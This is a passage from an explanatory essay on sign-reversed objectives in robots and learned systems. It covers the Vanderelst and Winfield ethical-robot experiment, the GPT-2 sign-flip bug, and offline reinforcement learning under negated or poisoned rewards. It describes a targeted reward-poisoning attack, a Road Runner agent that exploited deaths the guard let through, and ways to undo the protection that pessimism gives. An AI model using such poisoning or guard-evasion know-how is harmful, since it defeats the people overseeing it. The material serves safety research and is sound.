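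However, changing "at most 0" to "at least 1" in a program can also take just one line. A hard constraint therefore protects people from mistakes and changes elsewhere in the objective, including a negated task reward, but offers little protection from someone who can edit the constraint and knows what to replace it with.

### From programmed rules to learned scores

Nobody taught the assistant in the button experiment to be helpful. It ran a version of the Ethical Layer, which Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) designed in *An architecture for ethical robots* to enforce rules that somebody else had already settled. They chose the numbers 10 and 0.25 in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a planner uses an objective, but it does not directly show how well a robot learns one.

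Most of this also applies when the objective is learned. A planner needs a score for each predicted outcome, which could come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons or from a cost function inferred from demonstrations. A minus sign reverses either one, and whoever adds it does not need to understand what the network has learned.

A learned score is less dependable, though, than the programmed formula, which gives its lowest value exactly at the wrong button. A network may give its lowest value to a harmless situation that the teachers never showed. A planner maximising the negated score would then steer the robot towards that situation rather than towards the person. This would happen only by luck, and the extra labels that make a robot safer when its objective has not been reversed would also correct the error that protected the person.

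The same tension arises over how finely a score distinguishes between harms. Yudkowsky (2017) warned that if a hypothetical AI with general intelligence contained an exact representation of everything people value, V, a system that optimised V would be close in design to one that optimised −V. For a household robot, the equivalent of an exact V is a cost that ranks injuries correctly. If the objective were reversed, a crude cost like SafeVLA's, which counts every unsafe event equally, would reward the robot as much for nudging a chair as for scalding someone, while a cost weighted by severity would reward the scalding more. Severity weights still seem worth having, since a robot will spend far more time with its objective intact than reversed, but controlling who can edit the cost matters more as the cost becomes more detailed.

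### Does preventing harm provide the means to cause it?

Vanderelst and Winfield argue from their 18 runs that building ethical robots inevitably makes unethical ones possible. To keep a player away from the wrong button, the assistant has to predict where the player is going, how it will respond to a gesture and which result is bad for it. Making the player lose requires the same predictions. They also argue that the scope for abuse grows as robots get better at understanding people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions.

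Planning also has an advantage for robustness, but the same advantage makes a reversed objective more dangerous. In their paper on the Ethical Layer, Vanderelst and Winfield point out that a robot that simulates the consequences of its actions can predict them correctly even in a situation it has never met. This ability could help a robot protect people in circumstances its designers never thought of, or harm them there if its objective were reversed. However, correct prediction does not always lead to protection. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes an earlier experiment in which a robot had to stop two others from entering a danger zone. Every half second it reconsidered which one to intercept, and it often dithered between them. In one run both went in, although it could easily have reached one of them.

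The argument also assumes that the robot can choose a harmful action, as the assistant in the button experiment could. If the assistant had only been able to do nothing or point to the right button, negating its score would have made it withhold help, but it could not have misled a player who was already going the right way. Designers can leave harmful actions out where a robot's job allows it. The kitchen robot's job does not, because being able to carry a pot through a room full of people also makes it able to carry the pot into one of them.

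Some prevention requires little understanding. A robot that halts whenever something warm comes within a metre will prevent many burns without predicting how anybody will behave. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a joint paper, Alejandro Rosas compares robots of this sort to cash machines. Their designers use ethical principles to decide what the machine should do in each case, but the program contains only the resulting instructions. Somebody could still rewrite those instructions to make the robot dangerous, but they couldn't do it by reversing the sign of a general measure of harm, because the program doesn't contain one.

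The weakest step in the argument is the comparison with robots that have no explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that people can hack those robots too, but maintain, without testing it, that turning them into weapons is far harder. If the kitchen robot already detects people to steer around them, an attacker could probably write a new objective, such as reducing the distance to the nearest person, in a few lines. Reversing an existing score would then save very little work. Reversing the score would save much more work if the harm required detailed knowledge of a particular person, such as which advice that person tends to trust.

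The argument applies to systems that use an explicit objective while acting. A policy like SafeVLA's does not use one, and some robots that learn from recorded data still behave safely when somebody negates the reward before training. A separate guard might also block the actions that a reversed planner selects. Vanderelst and Winfield altered their own program, with full access to it, so their experiment shows that reversal is possible but not how likely it is.

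### A sign error at OpenAI

Reversal has happened by accident at least once, in the training of a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model r learned to predict their choices. Training then maximised

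$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where x is the passage, y the continuation, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second part, known as the KL penalty, keeps the text natural by penalising the new model for straying too far from the original. When everything worked, the method was a success. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters preferred the new model's positive continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

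During one reorganisation of the code, a bug changed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also changed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors together left the pull towards natural language in place. In effect, training maximised

$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

which rewards fluent text that the raters would hate. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon produced nothing else, however innocuous the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

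Unlike in the button experiment, the objective here came from human judgments, and nobody intended to reverse it. Because it was reversed, the model learned to produce what raters had been told to condemn most strongly. The faulty model was ready only after a whole training run, which left time to intervene. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater halt training, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord. A planning robot would leave no such time, because a sign error in its objective would affect its next action.

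The accident also bears on a proposal for making planners harder to reverse. In a comment on the blog post that announced Vanderelst and Winfield's results, a reader named Marius Stücheli suggested combining the judgments of whether an action is ethical and whether it is effective into one score. If someone negated that score, the robot would pursue a bad aim by ineffective means. Negating OpenAI's entire objective would have caused a similarly harmless failure, because the model would have produced incoherent text. But the bug left intact the part of the objective that kept the text fluent. An attacker could likewise negate only the ethical judgment if the two judgments remained separate terms in the code, so they would have to be much harder to separate than a reward and a penalty.

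### Authenticating a robot's rules

After the experiment, Winfield at first still supported building ethical robots. In the same blog post, from August 2016, Winfield wrote that their benefits far outweighed the risks and that in some applications, such as driverless cars, there might be no choice but to build them. Winfield's answer was to make a robot's ethics impossible to hack. Before using its ethical rules, the robot would have to get a cryptographic ticket from a secure server, and the ethical functions would not run without it.

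By February 2018, Winfield was no longer confident that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. "Now I'm not so sure," he wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Winfield, 2018). In the conference version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield express serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real robots that people depend on for their safety, even under strong governance. They describe three ways such a robot could go wrong. A manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. A user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might change the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons.

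The second of these risks had earlier looked like an advantage. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield recommended a separate Ethical Layer partly because different users might prefer different settings, and noted that engineers could check such a layer independently of the rest of the robot. The 2018 paper recommends hard-coding the rules so that neither users nor support engineers can reach them. That would remove the adjustable settings, but the layer would still be separate and therefore easy to find for anyone who breaks into the software.

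Vanderelst and Winfield do not think that encryption or authentication would stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys and use them to make altered rules look genuine to the robot. The proposal also would not stop a dishonest manufacturer, which would hold the keys legitimately and could approve its own harmful rules. And a ticket that authenticates only the rules would not reveal changes to the program that applies them. In the button experiment, the helpful and aggressive robots used the same score for the player, and the minus sign was added afterwards. Another commenter on Winfield's post suggested that the check should establish whether anyone had tampered with the system, not whether its ethics were right.

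It is also unclear what the robot should do when authentication fails. In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield proposed that the failure should disable the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules. Under the later design, an attacker could remove the kitchen robot's constraint by cutting the robot's connection to the server. The robot would then take the short route past the person, so a defence against reversal would have made erosion easier. Under the earlier design, the same attack would leave the robot standing still, holding a pot of boiling water. That is safer for the person in the kitchen, but a driverless car that shut down in fast traffic could cause a crash. A better fallback would be a simple routine stored on the robot itself, such as putting the pot down on the nearest clear surface or, for a car, pulling over.

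Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots, and they call for regulation and legislation. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no robots with explicit ethical rules were in real-world use yet, and that none seemed likely to be for some years.

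## Reversing the reward when a robot learns from recorded data

Reversing the sign of a planning robot's objective changes its next action, but a robot that learns from recorded data is affected only once someone retrains it, and the effect then depends on what the recordings contain. Two papers on offline reinforcement learning seem to disagree about that effect. Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learners often stay safe and do their task well even when every reward has the wrong sign. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) proved in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an efficient offline learner trained on fully negated rewards ends up with nearly the worst policy its data support.

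### The worst policy in the data

Xu and colleagues studied attackers who tamper with the rewards in a dataset before somebody else trains on it. Such an attacker may not know which algorithm the victim will use, so the proof relies on something that good offline algorithms have in common. It assumes that the learner finds a policy whose total reward is within a small amount δ of the best that the data support. Write J_r(π) for the expected total of reward r under policy π, and Π_μ for the set of supported policies. A learner trained on −r then finds a policy π̂ with

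$$J_{-r}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\mu}J_{-r}(\pi)-\delta$$

Negating a reward negates every policy's total, so this is the same as

$$J_{r}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi_\mu}J_{r}(\pi)+\delta$$

A learner that is good at finding the best recorded behaviour is therefore equally good at finding the worst, much as a reward model fits swapped preference labels as well as the original ones. The worst behaviour is the one with the lowest total reward, which is not necessarily harmful. For example, if the reward only penalises time taken, the worst policy the data supports is the slowest one.

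### A grid with lava and a key

Li and colleagues explain their result with a small example. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other step. In 100 of the dataset's 500 runs, the robot takes the best route to the key and stays there until the 20 steps are over. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops.

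Behaviour cloning, which here copied the most frequent action in each state, learned to walk into the lava and scored −1.19. A pessimistic method called PEVI scored 0.92, the highest score possible, whether the researchers trained it with the true rewards, zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its estimate of the value of action a in state s at step h as

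$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h+\overline V_{h+1}-\Gamma_h$$

The first term is the recorded reward, and the second is the average estimated value of the states that followed. The penalty Γ is small for actions that appear often in the data and grows as examples become scarcer. In Li and colleagues' version, an action with no examples gets a fixed, very low value.

Suppose that value is −10, and ignore the small penalties and the reward for ordinary steps. With the negated reward, the robot gets 1 for entering the lava and −1 for reaching the key. No recording shows what happens after the robot enters the lava, so the estimate for the rest of the run is −10, and entering the lava is worth 1 − 10 = −9. The recordings do show that the robot stands still and earns nothing after reaching the key, so the key is worth −1. The robot therefore goes to the key, even though the lava has the higher reward.

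This works only because the recordings stopped at the lava. If those 400 runs had continued to the twentieth step, entering the lava would have been worth about 1, and the negated reward would have sent the robot into it, as Xu and colleagues' theorem predicts.

### The hidden data constraint

The grid is one case of the unwritten CMDP that, as Li and colleagues proved, a sufficiently pessimistic learner comes close to solving:

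$$\max_\pi\ J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\}\Big]\le 0$$

Here r̃ is the reward recorded in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, and μ(s, a) is how often the data include action a in state s. The sum therefore counts only steps outside the data. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

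The constraint applies to the whole run, so it excludes the step into the lava even though that step appears in the data 400 times. A rule against unrecorded actions would permit the step. But no recorded action follows it, so a robot that takes it must then leave the data, just as a robot that enters a backward reachable tube can no longer avoid failure. Behaviour cloning does not look ahead in this way, which is why it failed on the same recordings.

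No algorithm in the proof contains the constraint explicitly. Pessimism has the same effect as subtracting a finite penalty for leaving the data. The proof assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the learner is pessimistic enough to outweigh them. If an engineer multiplied the rewards by 100 without making the learner more pessimistic, leaving the data could become worthwhile, just as tripling the kitchen robot's task reward made it worthwhile to pass close to the person.

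Staying within the data helps only if the recorded behaviour is mostly acceptable. Li and colleagues call this condition a *positive data bias* and describe two common ways it arises. The data may come from experts, so that the robot can stay within the data only by copying them. Or people may stop runs that are going badly, as in the grid, so that the longest recordings show the best behaviour.

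### Sixteen thousand trained policies

To see how often datasets have this property in practice, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on 30 datasets. Half the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated walking and running robots. The others came from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer.

The true reward for the hopper, a one-legged D4RL robot, encourages staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalizes every step it stays upright. The policy that generated the medium-quality data kept the hopper upright for an average of 457 steps out of 1,000. ATAC, one of two algorithms in the study with provable pessimism, used this data with the negated reward to train a policy that kept it upright for 998. That policy scored 91.5 on a scale where random actions score about 0 and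 an expert about 100, compared with 84.8 for ATAC with the true reward.

A robot can also stay upright without doing its task well. One hopper dataset records everything that a policy did while it was still learning. After PSPI, the other provably pessimistic algorithm, was trained on this dataset with the negated reward, the hopper never fell, but it scored only 31.0, compared with 101.4 with the true reward.

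Each Meta-World dataset contained 10 runs from a scripted controller and 100 noisier versions. Averaged over the 15 tasks, ATAC succeeded in 73% of tests with the true reward and 71% with the negated one. Behaviour cloning also succeeded in 71%, so ATAC must have learned nearly everything from the recordings. For IQL, a popular algorithm without explicit pessimism, negating the reward lowered the average from 69% to 56%. Li and colleagues had changed the tasks so that a run ended as soon as it succeeded. In the original version, all runs last 500 steps, good or bad, and the data do not generally favour success.

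These 2023 experiments used only simulators. Li and colleagues say image observations still need to be tested, so the results may not carry over to robots that learn from cameras.

### Where the effect disappears

Runs of the half-cheetah, another D4RL robot, all last 1,000 steps however badly it moves, so good runs are no longer than bad ones, and a policy can stay within the data without moving well. One of the robot's datasets mixes recordings of a mediocre policy, which scores 40.7, with those of an expert, which scores 88.1. ATAC scored 91.5 after training on this mixture with the true reward. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 41.0, and PSPI and CQL, another widely used offline algorithm, scored about 42, all close to the mediocre policy's score.

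Diverse data cause a similar problem, because a learner can stay within them in many ways. On recordings of policies that were still learning, negating the reward lowered ATAC's score from 101.5 to 48.1 for the hopper and from 85.7 to 42.3 for a two-legged robot called walker2d. The varied data that engineers usually want make the learner depend more on a correct reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) similarly found that a learner for factory scheduling gained more from recordings of random schedules than from narrower recordings of better ones, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer tracked how soon the work was finished.

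CQL scored far lower on walker2d when the rewards were wrong, but the cause may have been deleted data rather than the rewards. On the medium-quality data it scored 81.4 with the true reward, 14.5 with the negated one and 2.0 with zeros. In all the datasets with altered rewards, Li and colleagues had deleted the moments when the robot fell, because a recorded fall would have let the robot stay within the data by lying on the ground. When they made the same deletion but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1, while ATAC's score barely changed, from 86.8 to 86.4. They suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable when no recording has a marked end.

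Pessimistic training also cannot produce a skill that the data lack. Walker2d robots trained with ATAC on recordings of random movement fell after about 228 steps with the true reward and 215 with the negated one.

The successes may also be somewhat overstated. For each dataset and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the one that scored best on the real task. Somebody who had negated the reward by accident would not know to do this, and an attacker would choose the worst setting. The choice was also sometimes unreliable. In one case, PSPI kept the hopper up for 925 steps in the two training runs used to pick the setting, but for an average of 546 in ten new ones.

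### Safe data and mixed data

In both papers, an offline learner looks for the policy that earns the most recorded reward, whether or not that reward is correct, among the policies that stay within the data. If the reward is negated, that policy is the worst one the data support. It is still safe if everything in the data is safe, but if the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, it may be the most dangerous behaviour recorded.

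Both papers used D4RL, so their scores can be compared. The table gives the score with the true reward, followed by the score with every reward negated.

| Data | Xu and colleagues | Li and colleagues, using ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, one medium policy | CQL: 81.8 / 67.7 | 86.8 / 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | TD3+BC: 105.9 / 16.9 | 104.2 / 90.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | TD3+BC: 91.0 / 13.1 | 91.5 / 41.0 |
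| Hopper, policy still learning | CQL: 85.2 / 0.7 | 101.5 / 48.1 |
| Walker2d, policy still learning | IQL: 80.2 / −0.2 | 85.7 / 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, policy still learning | IQL: 44.3 / 1.1 | 47.4 / 40.3 |

In the first row, where all the data came from a single policy, both learners kept more than four fifths of their score. Losses were usually larger on mixed data, but they also depended heavily on the algorithm. On the hopper's mixed data, TD3+BC lost 84% of its score and ATAC only 13%. The settings that Li and colleagues chose for ATAC probably explain part of this gap. To judge whether a reversed reward would be harmless, a robot's builders therefore need to know how pessimistic the algorithm is, even if the recordings look safe.

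The hot pot shows the same pattern. Negating the whole penalised reward again makes the short route score 20 and the long one 14, but a sufficiently pessimistic robot can choose only among the routes in its recordings:

| Routes in the recordings | Choice with the correct reward | Choice with the negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | Long | Long |
| Both | Long | Short |
| Short only | Short | Short |

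A robot that learns only from recordings of the long route keeps away from the person even when the reward is negated. If some of those recordings were slower than others, negating the reward would make the robot slower, but it would still keep its distance. If the recordings include both routes, the robot can learn from them how to do harm.

### When the guarantee applies

Li and colleagues state the safety result as a corollary. A policy learned offline will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data from start to finish. The learner must also be pessimistic enough and have enough data. The proof does not account for the practical difficulty of finding such a policy. The result holds for any reward within the assumed bounds.

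The policy that collected the data does not have to be safe. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web page by Li, Misra and colleagues, gives the example of a hopper whose data came from a policy that often falls, but the recording stops just before each fall. In the kitchen, a supervisor could get safe data from an unsafe robot by halting it and ending the recording each time it approached somebody. The supervisor would have to do this before the robot reached a state from which it could not avoid the person, because data that include such a state are not safe in any useful sense.

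An engineer can also delete unsafe steps afterwards. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, in which two simulated robots circle inside a boundary, drive to goals, press buttons or push objects. They removed every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true task reward. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safe-learning method for each dataset, which also had the unsafe steps and knew the cost limit.

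ATAC kept within the cost limit on nine datasets, PSPI on six and the specialised methods on seven. This is a good result for algorithms whose only information about cost was the missing steps. On the four circle datasets, however, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit, while the specialised methods' costs were between 0.7 and 2.5 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these recordings, since the other methods struggled too. Another possibility is that deleting steps left fragments that no policy could follow without going outside the data, which would break the second condition of the corollary.

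Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. Each score is an average of three training runs, and the limit on total cost was lenient, at about 34 per run. They also did not negate the reward in this experiment. Their evidence that robots stay safe under a negated reward comes from the hopper and walker2d, where the only danger was falling over.

### Negating only some of the rewards

An accident or an attack may affect only part of a dataset. Xu and colleagues observed that when they negated fewer than half of the rewards at random, the learner usually did almost as well as before. They could not prove a strong guarantee, but the arithmetic resembles that of randomly swapped preference labels. If a share p of the rewards changes sign at random, the average recorded reward for any action becomes

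$$(1-2p)\,r(s,a)$$

Reversing each reward with a probability p of 30% shrinks it to 40% of its true value on average, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. In the experiments, five of the six scores stayed within 6% of the original. The sixth, for CQL trained on recordings made while the hopper was still learning, fell from 85.2 to 25.1. Some individual rewards are still wrong, and a learner with few examples of an action may not average out the errors.

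Choosing which rewards to change does more damage than changing them at random. Xu and colleagues' attack first trains one policy on negated rewards, to find out what bad behaviour the data support. It then trains several good policies, the first on the normal rewards and each later one on a copy of the data that gives low rewards to actions close to those of the good policies already found. Finally, it raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy's and lowers those for actions close to the good policies'. The total change was no larger than in the random attack, but the average score across the six datasets fell from 81.4 to 55.2, compared with 69.1 for random negation and 16.5 for full negation. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this idea by concentrating the changes on the data points to which training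 is most sensitive.

A sufficiently pessimistic learner stays within behaviour that the data support, however an attacker alters the rewards. If the recordings are safe, the attacker can make the robot slow or useless but cannot teach it a dangerous action without also adding recordings.

### New trials after training

The protection lasts only as long as the robot learns from the same data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts pessimism, which keeps a learner within its data, with the optimism common in learning by trial, which encourages it to go beyond that data. An optimistic learner raises its estimates for uncertain actions so that the robot tries them and learns what they do.

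Developers often want to train a robot on recordings first and then improve it through practice. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) examined the resulting distribution shift, in which the robot meets situations that differ from those in its original data. The paper focused on keeping performance from collapsing, but the shift also matters for safety. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned from recordings of the long route only, with the negated reward, and now starts to practise. Sooner or later it tries the short route and earns 20 instead of 14. That trial becomes part of its data, and after enough such trials the hidden constraint no longer excludes the short route. Even a learner that remains pessimistic would then choose it. If the robot practised with the correct reward, it would instead learn that the short route is worse,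 but only by carrying boiling water past somebody.

Someone with access to the training program could remove the protection without any new trials. In PEVI's formula, changing the minus sign before Γ to a plus turns pessimism into optimism. If unrecorded actions also received a high value instead of a low one, the robot would prefer whatever was missing from its data, including everything its teachers had been careful to avoid. It would favor unfamiliar actions whether or not they were harmful, so this would not be an exact reversal, but the difference would be small if its teachers had left out little except dangerous actions.

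### A correct reward with bad data

The same mechanism can make a robot unsafe even when its reward is right. If every recording shows the short route, the robot has no evidence about the long one and assumes that it turns out badly. It might value the long route at −30 instead of its true −14, and would then take the short route, which scores −20 and carries the pot past the person. Raising the penalty would not help if the learner were pessimistic enough to rule out unrecorded routes.

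Li and colleagues warn about this in connection with social prejudice. An offline learner can pick up a bias from the behaviour of the people who recorded the data, and relabelling the data with a different reward will not easily correct it. For example, a wheelchair could learn to cut in front of slower pedestrians if every driver in its recordings did so. The remedy is to record the missing behaviour. An attacker could therefore also make a robot dangerous without changing any rewards, by deleting the recordings that show the safe alternative.

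### Training on wrong rewards as a test

Because an offline learner draws on both the reward and the range of its data, good behaviour after normal training does not reveal which of them is responsible. Li and colleagues propose to find out by training on wrong rewards as well. Let J_zero, J_rand and J_neg be the true returns of policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards, and let Ĵ* be an estimate of the best possible return. Their measure of how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour is

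$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\big\{\hat J^{*}-\min\{J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}\},\,0\big\}}$$

The measure's denominator is the loss caused by the most damaging of the three wrong rewards. If the best score is taken as 100, ATAC's worst result on the medium-quality hopper data was 91.5, a loss of 8.5, so the measure is 100/8.5, or about 12. On the half-cheetah's mixed data, the worst result was 41.0, so the measure is 100/59, or about 1.7. The measure is infinite if none of the wrong rewards causes a loss.

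Researchers who study reward learning already use tests of this kind, but they want the opposite outcome. They need the robot to fail with a meaningless reward, because otherwise its success doesn't show how well it learned the right one. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) looked for tasks on which an all-zero or constant reward fails. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checked its datasets with the same three wrong rewards as Li and colleagues. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose recordings from Meta-World on which random and constant rewards do not work. The existence of such recordings confirms that the strong results on that benchmark depended on how Li and colleagues had collected and labelled their data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active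 Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the score with a zero reward as a baseline, and notes that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when all the data come from experts.

The formula needs some adaptation for safety, because it measures lost performance, and a robot can lose performance without becoming dangerous. The hopper that never fell but scored 31.0 would get a value of at most 1.4, nearly as low as the formula allows for a positive score. Counting falls, collisions or other unsafe events after each training run would be more informative.

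The choice of wrong rewards also matters. Negating a reward for speed produces a slow robot, which reveals little about whether the data contain anything harmful. A harder test would be to train the kitchen robot, in a simulator, on a reward for getting as close to the person as possible. If it still kept its distance at several settings of pessimism, that would be good evidence that the recordings contain no way of reaching the person.

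## A separate learned guard that blocks unsafe actions

Safe recordings protect a robot from a reversed reward only until it starts collecting data of its own. A guard doesn't depend on what the policy has learned or on what reward it was trained for. The policy proposes an action a in state s, and the guard calculates a safety margin Δ(s, a). In the notation of *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the robot then carries out

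$$\begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(s,a)>\Delta_{\min}\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where Δ_min is a threshold and π_safe is the fallback policy. The task reward appears nowhere in this rule. If somebody reversed the kitchen robot's objective and the policy proposed carrying the pot into the person, the guard would still compare the same margin with the same threshold, and might make the robot stop.

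Safety then depends on how well the guard judges the margin. A guard can learn to judge it from people by imitating their decisions to intervene or by learning a mathematical function that marks the edge of the safe region.

### A person, then a classifier

*Trial without Error* tested imitation in three Atari games. The researchers counted it as catastrophic to move the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot the barriers that shelter the player in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner.

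For about 4.5 hours, a researcher watched a new agent learn a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. Every frame became a training example, made up of the picture, the proposed action and whether the researcher had blocked it. A neural network learned from these examples to predict the researcher's decisions, then took over as the guard for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

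The network scored how likely the person would be to block an action, so the researchers had to choose a threshold above which the guard would block it. Because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, they recommend starting with a threshold so low that the guard blocks far too much, then raising it until the agent can learn the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the guard caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the guard reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

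### An agent that had been rewarded for catastrophes

One of the Pong tests comes close to a reversal. The researchers trained an agent on a modified game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone, then added a guard trained on a different agent's play. The guard blocked every catastrophe, and the agent then mastered Pong. The same guard worked with agents that had other network designs and another learning algorithm.

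This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. Pong's catastrophe depends on little more than the height of the paddle, and 120 examples of it were enough to train the guard. The agent had also learned to cause catastrophes when no guard blocked it, but it went on to master the game, so by then it was presumably playing for the ordinary score. An agent still rewarded for catastrophes would have had a reason to keep trying actions until it found one that the guard failed to block.

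Something similar happened in Road Runner, although nobody had reversed the reward. In this game, some deaths lead to a higher score. With the first version of the guard, deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent reached situations unlike the guard's training examples, and the guard let fatal actions through. The agent learned to repeat the deaths that raised its score, and its death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no guard.

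The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the guard, then retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A modest number of wrong labels had therefore been enough to make the guard much less effective.

### Why the guard had to stay

The researchers also tested an agent that had a person overseeing the first few hours of training but no guard afterward. From then on, the agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing prevented it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could earn in an episode. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them.

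To find out why, the researchers counted how often a guarded Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it picked actions at random according to their probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions picked at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
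| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not. The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided catastrophes, it no longer had recent experience of them, and further training overwrote what it had learned. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent's learned avoidance eroded during ordinary training, with an unchanged objective. The guard did not erode in this way because nobody was retraining it.

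### The cost of labels

Watching an agent takes time, and most of what the overseer sees is harmless. The researchers estimate the total as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed to train the guard. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

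The ratio was this low only because a new agent blunders constantly. After it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the labelling would have taken

$$0.8\ \text{s}\times100{,}000\times120=9{,}600{,}000\ \text{s},$$

or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, they estimate that it would take at least a year to see an agent reach every ledge from which it could fall. So the better a robot already behaves, the more expensive it becomes to train a guard for it in this way. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator. A deliberately reversed policy would be useful for that.

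A second problem with rare interventions is that a guard trained to imitate them can do well on its training examples by letting every action through, as *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) points out. The paper's remedy is to also train the network to recognize from the camera image whether a person is in view.

### Control barrier functions

A classifier's record on past examples says little about its next decision. Control engineers have a kind of guard that comes with a proof. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a robot whose state x changes at a rate that depends on the state and on the control input u, such as motor commands:

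$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

A function h divides the states into safe ones, where h(x) ≥ 0, and unsafe ones, where h(x) < 0. It is a *control barrier function* if in every state the robot has some input for which

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe region, more slowly nearer the edge, and not at all at the edge. If the inputs always satisfy this inequality and vary smoothly enough with the state, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

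Suppose the kitchen robot can change its speed instantly and must stay at least a metre away from a person who is standing still. Let h be its distance from the person minus 1 metre, and let α(h) = 2h.

| Distance | h | What the inequality requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 | Approach at no more than 2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | Approach at no more than 1 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.1 | Approach at no more than 0.2 m/s |
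| 1.0 m | 0 | Come no closer |
| 0.9 m | −0.1 | Back away at 0.2 m/s or faster |

Enforcing the inequality also brings the robot back if noise or a model error pushes it out of the safe region, as the last row shows.

To turn the inequality into a guard, engineers look for the input closest to the one that the policy proposed:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\,\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

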